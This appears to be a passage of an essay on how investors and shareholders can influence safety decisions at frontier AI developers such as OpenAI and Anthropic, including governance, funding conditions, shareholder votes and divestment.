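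Within three days of the dismissal, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Other investors pressed for Altman's return, and Reuters reported that some were looking into suing the board. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was also in doubt. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

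OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman. But Microsoft could supply the money and computing power OpenAI needed, and could offer jobs to its staff. The employees mattered at least as much as the investors, and they also had shares to sell, so it is hard to say which group forced the board to reinstate him.

However, this episode was a poor test of whether investors would overturn a safety decision. The law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. If they had dismissed him for releasing a dangerous model and said so, more employees and investors might have sided with them.

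Microsoft also had a direct part in OpenAI's safety decisions. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review the most capable models before either company released them. This gave Microsoft both test results and a say, which is more than most investors get. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Microsoft nonetheless tested GPT-4 with users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. A strategic investor also wants to sell the model, so it may be in more of a hurry to release it than the developer is.

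When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, investors exchanged their rights to a limited share of the profits for ordinary shares with no limit on returns. Microsoft received about 27% of the company, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee can stop a release.

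Microsoft owns more of OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation does, but it cannot choose the company's board. It kept the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, so OpenAI's safety committee might need Microsoft's cooperation to withdraw a model that Microsoft was already selling.

On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic have similar governance. At both, a body with a mission picks most or all of the directors, and the largest corporate investors do not. Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the general vote, which Altman never had, so investors could not easily remove or reinstate them. But Anthropic rents its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If its trust replaced the board over a safety dispute, those companies' willingness to keep supplying it could matter as much as it did at OpenAI.

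### How investors took the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, two months before the listing, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

Investors quoted in coverage of the listing talked mainly about returns. Gavin Ezekowitz, chief investment officer of BFA Global Investors, told Moran that Anthropic would win "a large slice of the opportunity". Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invested early, called the listing one of the best ways to invest in AI applications, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Neither remark is for or against a slowdown. Comments from two people promoting or judging a share sale in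 November are also weak evidence of what investors thought of an essay in September.

Prices are also hard to interpret. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' future shares. The essay clearly did not scare buyers away. But Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier, and growth that fast could make a large discount for caution hard to detect. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when the essay appeared, so no one can check how their price moved in response.

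The Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and the listing. Analysts blamed fears of an AI bubble and doubts that so much spending on data centres would pay off. An investor who sells because AI may earn too little is making a different judgement from one who sells because it may kill people, but both push the price down.

Buyers may also have believed that the essay would cost them nothing. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless its rivals do too. It also told investors that it would lose to those rivals if it failed to get its models to help build better ones. Amodei was less conditional on the day of the listing, when he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record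 IPO*. We can't tell from the share price which version buyers believed.

### Is it safer to keep investors out?

Anthropic argues for limiting investors' power because shareholders usually want quick profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside pressure. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes that the votes also make a hostile takeover harder. This protection matters more for a frontier developer than for most companies, because a hostile buyer would get the model's weights and could switch off its safeguards.

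The founders, though, have their own reasons to hurry. Each has a stake worth about $20 billion, and although they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, each would still keep about $4 billion. They may also want to win. Taking away the shareholders' votes does not reduce the founders' ambitions or competition from OpenAI.

Shareholders sometimes ask for caution too. At Meta, whose founder controls the vote, activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. A board that had to listen to the activists might have acted sooner. Their warning was also useful to ordinary shareholders, who ended up bearing part of the cost.

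The comparison has limits because the harm to children had been happening for years, activists could point to victims, and the harm eventually cost the company too. A precaution against a pandemic costs money every year and will probably never appear to have prevented anything. Most shareholders would find such a precaution much easier to vote against, so giving them control of Anthropic would be more likely to weaken its precautions than to strengthen them.

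That is a stronger argument for keeping the decision away from shareholders than for giving so much power to the founders. The trust could restrain both, since its members are not supposed to profit from a release. But the founders can overrule it with the help of employees, many of whom own valuable shares. By the time it listed, Anthropic had also used its exemption from some Nasdaq rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that oversees board nominations and corporate governance. Independent directors normally fill that committee so that executives have less influence over who supervises them.

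## What can investors do to reduce the risk?

An investor who cannot outvote a developer's founders can still attach conditions to new money, question the board, criticize the company publicly or invest elsewhere. Few investors have used these powers to reduce catastrophic risk, and those who have done so have had little visible effect.

### Conditions on money

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case needs $5 billion to train its next model, and the venture fund organises the investors. The investors could pay half at once and the rest only after an independent laboratory had tested a partly trained version for dangerous knowledge of viruses and reported to the board. If the developer couldn't finish training without the second payment, it would have to allow the test.

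The $2.5 billion should depend on the test taking place, not on the model passing it. If it depended on a pass, the developer would look for an easy test, and the laboratory might fear losing future work if it failed the model. The investors could also require that the board see the results at least two weeks before any release.

Before investing, a fund can ask who at the developer has the power to stop a release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether they could still use that power if the developer missed a revenue target. One way is to ask who last delayed a release, how long the delay lasted and what happened to that person's bonus.

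A lender could write similar terms into a loan. Some companies already pay less interest if they meet environmental targets, and an AI developer could pay less if it reported every model's escape from a test environment within a week. On a $10 billion loan, a rate 0.25 percentage points lower would save the developer $25 million a year. That might pay for good reporting, but it wouldn't stop the developer from releasing a profitable model.

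| Action | How it could reach a decision about training or release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on new funding | The developer cannot pay for training until it meets them | Another investor may ask for less |
| Board oversight | Directors see test results and can order a delay | The investor may have no seat |
| Loan covenants | Breaking a promise costs money | A cash shortage can make the developer hurry |
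| Due diligence | Bad answers lead to a lower price or a refusal | It ends once the investor has paid |
| Proposals and votes | Directors may fear losing support | Founders may control the result |
| Public pressure | Staff, customers and politicians may join in | The developer can ignore it |
| Refusal to invest | The developer has less money for training | Others may supply it |
| Sale of shares | A lower price makes new shares and staff cost more | The developer loses no cash |

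Most funding contracts are private, so some investors may have asked for terms like these, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have lost money over a dangerous test result. In November 2023, about 35 venture firms signed voluntary commitments, organised by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs, to encourage the start-ups they fund to forecast risks, test their products and be open about how they work. The commitments covered ordinary AI products as well as powerful ones, and firms that ignored them faced no penalty except perhaps damage to their reputation.

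### Shareholder proposals

In the United States, someone who has owned $2,000 of a listed company's shares for three years can usually put a proposal to its annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report. Even if shareholders approved such a proposal, it would be slow to affect a decision about training an AI model, because the board would have to commission the report, the report would have to reveal a danger, and the directors would have to act on it.

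No recent AI shareholder proposal at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft has come close to passing. Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The table also includes figures for advertising from Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, and figures for Microsoft from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

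| Company | Subject of the proposal | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Unethical use of outside data in AI | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Alphabet | Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | – |
| Alphabet | Making the audit committee responsible for AI | – | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | Data centres and climate targets | – | 7.4% |
| Amazon | Data centres and climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% |
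| Meta | Unethical use of outside data in AI | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Meta | Data centres and climate targets | – | 6.9% |
| Microsoft | Customers' use of AI and cloud services to abuse human rights | Over 26% | Vote due on 8 December |

The totals understate other shareholders' support at two of the companies, because founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. If the founders opposed the proposal on outside data, it still won only about a quarter of everyone else's votes at each company. Other shareholders were much more supportive of ending the founders' extra votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis on the data site sec-api.io, estimates that without the shares that carry ten votes each, support for one vote per share at Alphabet would have been 96% instead of 31%.

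No founder has a majority at Amazon, but more than four-fifths of the votes still went against the most popular AI proposal. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, attributes the decline in support for climate proposals to disappointing results and a political backlash.

These proposals all concern privacy, human rights, the climate or general oversight. None that Glass Lewis describes would have a company report on pandemics, cyberattacks on a power grid or loss of control. The proposal about Alphabet's audit committee could have covered such dangers, but PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* shows that its wording was about the human rights of users and other stakeholders. The Microsoft proposal is indirectly useful, because a host that looks for customers who abuse human rights might also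 notice one that is building a weapon.

There is little sign that the votes changed how any of these companies train or release models. Microsoft did cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. But that was more than two months before the vote at Microsoft's annual meeting, and the newspaper's report probably influenced the decision more than the proposal shareholders had filed.

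The clearest concession to a shareholder was about procedure. In September 2026, Microsoft promised the activist Paul Chesser that for another year it would keep its existing rules on who can submit proposals, according to CNA's *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, had announced a plan to stop overseeing the proposal process and leave it to the states. Chesser's group had begun filing proposals to keep the rules before that announcement, and Microsoft agreed after it.

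The SEC had already stopped ruling on whether companies could keep particular proposals off the ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed that it could exclude only five, and four reached a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. So a shareholder who wanted to ask Amazon about biological weapons might never get the question onto the ballot.

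### What large funds say they expect

A large fund can also tell companies what it wants and vote against directors who fall short. Norges Bank Investment Management invests Norway's oil wealth and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by chief executive Tangen and governance chief Smith Ihenacho, sets out the fund's expectations, which date from August 2023. The fund says boards should be accountable for AI, outsiders should check AI systems regularly, and systems that pose particularly severe risks to people or society should have additional controls.

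Those words are broad enough to cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen. But the fund does not say what controls it wants or how severe a risk must be, and it names harms like misinformation, discrimination and loss of privacy. A year later, Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that companies generally needed to do more, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024).

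Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) found that none of the 25 largest asset managers or 25 largest public pension funds in the US mentioned AI in their voting policies. San Francisco's pension fund does mention it, but generally votes against directors over AI only after poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. The British pension fund Railpen also considers harm to society, but it too waits for evidence of "egregious social impact". Under either policy, a fund would generally not vote against directors over an AI-enabled pandemic until people had died.

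Some fund managers ask about specific safeguards before anything goes wrong. *Shaping the future of ethical AI*, by the British manager Sarasin, recommends that developers of large language models hire people to attack their systems, and it lists cyber threats among the subjects Sarasin has raised with Alphabet. Federated Hermes concentrates on companies that build AI into business software, partly because smaller companies give investors better access to their executives. A pension fund with almost no influence over Anthropic could follow Federated Hermes's example and ask a software company how it checks the laboratories that buy its products.

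### Appeals about catastrophe

In October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, wrote to Anthropic asking it to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Levine oversees the city's pension funds, which had $330 billion in assets at the end of August. His letter is the clearest case of a large investor objecting because of catastrophic risk. He cited the catastrophic risks described in the company's own prospectus, according to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA*.

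The city's funds had only $7 million in Anthropic (CNA, *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*), held through private equity. This was about $2 of every $100,000 they managed. Withdrawing it would have made no difference to the company. The funds would also buy more after the listing, regardless of Levine's wishes, because they track an index that Anthropic was due to join. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* quotes his office as saying that the funds would "automatically become long-term investors".

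SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged the underwriter, Morgan Stanley, to postpone Anthropic's share sale. It then wrote to prospective investors on 10 November to advise caution, and Anthropic listed nine days later.

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Nobel prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. Most signed as scientists, lawyers or technologists rather than as investors. Their appeal to would-be buyers did not visibly reduce demand for the shares (the appeal is covered in Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*).

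More investors may be worried about AI than have spoken up. At a PRI event in London, 66% of poll respondents thought AI had at least as much potential as climate change to cause losses over the next five years. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for PRI, report the poll and complain that investors were largely absent from the United Nations' first global meeting on AI governance. But people at a responsible investment conference are not typical investors, and the poll asked about AI risk in general.

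### Does selling the shares help?

When an investor sells shares in a developer, the developer loses no money, because another investor buys the shares. Selling can affect the developer only indirectly, by lowering the share price and so raising the developer's cost of capital, the return investors expect for their money.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much a company's required return rises when some investors refuse to hold its shares. It rises because the other investors have to hold more of the shares than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. The increase depends on how much of the world's wealth is held by investors who refuse, how large the shunned companies are, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market. If the shares move closely with the market, they resemble many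 others, so the remaining investors will hold more of them for only a slightly higher return.

Suppose investors want 0.5 percentage points of yearly return for bearing the risk specific to one developer. If investors with a tenth of all wealth refuse to hold its shares, the others must each hold about 11% more, so the return they want for that risk also rises by about 11%, or 0.06 points. A developer selling $10 billion of new shares would then have to offer about $6 million a year in extra expected profit, which is unlikely to make it cancel a model it expects to earn billions. If investors with half of all wealth refused, the increase would be 0.5 points.

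Berk and van Binsbergen found that ethical investing in the United States had changed companies' cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. Investors with more than 80% of all investable wealth would have to refuse to buy a company's shares to change its cost of capital by one percentage point. The researchers concluded that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and vote.

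In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reach a similar conclusion by asking what each shareholder would choose. The precaution from the earlier example costs a developer $1 billion a year and saves society an average of $5 billion. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would pay $1,000 of the cost. If her vote decided the matter, she would approve the precaution as long as she valued a dollar saved by strangers at more than one five-millionth of a dollar of her own, as almost anyone does. The precaution therefore passes if most shareholders are even slightly unselfish, know what it would achieve, and vote as if the outcome depended on them.

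If she sells instead, she barely affects the price, and selfish investors buy the shares that unselfish ones sell, along with the votes attached to them.

### Where the theories break down

The argument for voting assumes that investors' votes decide what the company does. That is not true at Anthropic, Meta or Alphabet, where founders can outvote everyone else. Hart could sign the MisAnthropic Statement without contradicting his theory, because buying Anthropic's shares would not give the public a deciding vote.

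Voting also requires shareholders to know which decision is dangerous. They can see from a climate report how much carbon a company emits, but they have no comparable figure for the chance that a new model will help someone make a pathogen. The $5 billion benefit in the example depends on an invented probability, and a shareholder who thought that probability was 100 times too high would reasonably vote no.

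Berk and van Binsbergen's argument against selling depends on a large market in which somebody will always supply the money at a slightly higher price. But a private developer that needs $30 billion in a few months may have only a dozen investors able to provide most of it. If four of them refuse together, the developer may have to train a smaller model or wait six months, either of which would affect it much more than a change of 0.06 points in its cost of capital.

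Anthropic depended on new capital in its early years, but it has so much cash after its listing that it now has little reason to worry about the price of raising more. A low share price could still hurt it by making it more expensive to pay staff in shares. OpenAI may list in 2027, so it still wants money from prospective shareholders. To use that leverage, they would need to agree on their conditions before the sale.

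Even where selling has little financial effect, an investor has a good reason to sell if it doesn't want to profit from something it thinks is wrong, but it should not expect the sale to make anyone safer. A public sale with a clear explanation might embarrass the developer, though an investor can threaten to do this only once. The city's pension funds can't easily make that threat while they track an index. Levine could ask their managers to track a version that excludes Anthropic, but the funds would then have no votes or standing to complain as shareholders.

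### Should investors fund a developer that claims to be safer?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up a competitor that they said would put safety first. They argue that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that precautions are affordable and speak to governments with some authority.

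Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has warned about extinction from AI for years, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has said his investments are a way to displace money from people who care less about safety. His argument is strongest for early investors, because a company chooses its legal structure and forms its habits while it is young and has few funders. Anthropic has also had some influence on other developers. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied its precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks.

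Tallinn has also worried that backing another frontier developer spreads the technology, and critics think this harm outweighs the benefits. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting this to investors as an advantage. It also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and of dropping its promises to pause unilaterally when it revised its policy in February 2026. If that last accusation is fair, investors who backed Anthropic for its caution got a less careful company than they expected.

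Liron Shapira, who comments on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks their sincerity makes matters worse. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Shapira argued that a company that takes the danger seriously and builds the technology anyway makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport) reports that the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

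Whether funding a careful developer reduces the risk depends on how much safer that developer is than its rivals and how much its presence speeds up the race. Nobody has measured either. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a reckless developer leads and 6% if a careful one does. If new funding raises the careful developer's chance of leading from 30% to 50%, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 8.8% to 8%. But the extra competition may also leave every developer less time for safety work. If that raises the 10% and 6% chances by a tenth, to 11% and 6.6%, the overall chance returns to 8.8%. If it raises them by more, the funding increases the risk.

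A careful leader could also use its position to slow other developers down. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the world's frontier developers pause together, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Supporters can fairly say that a developer outside the frontier would have nothing to offer in such a deal. Critics can reply that the condition is so hard to meet that the company can keep racing while asking for a pause. Competitors do not always copy a careful company, either. OpenAI kept offering zero data retention after Anthropic withdrew it.

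The investor's financial stake can bias her decision. If she bought shares to make a developer safer, they may be worth a fortune five years later, and she would lose much of it if the developer stopped development. That may make it easier for her to believe that the latest model is safe. Promising her profits to charity removes only part of the problem, because the charity would also lose money if development stopped.

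I find Tallinn's argument plausible for an early investor who gets a board seat or binding conditions. It is weak for someone who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026, when far more people wanted shares than could get them and the public's votes could not outweigh the founders'. That purchase did not improve the careful developer's chance of leading, and it gave the buyer little influence over the company. But by the same reasoning, it also did little to speed up the race.

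Anyone who invests to gain influence should decide beforehand what would make them stop, such as a release despite a failed test on biological weapons. They should also tell someone who owns no shares what they decided, because that person will find it easier to notice when the condition has been met.
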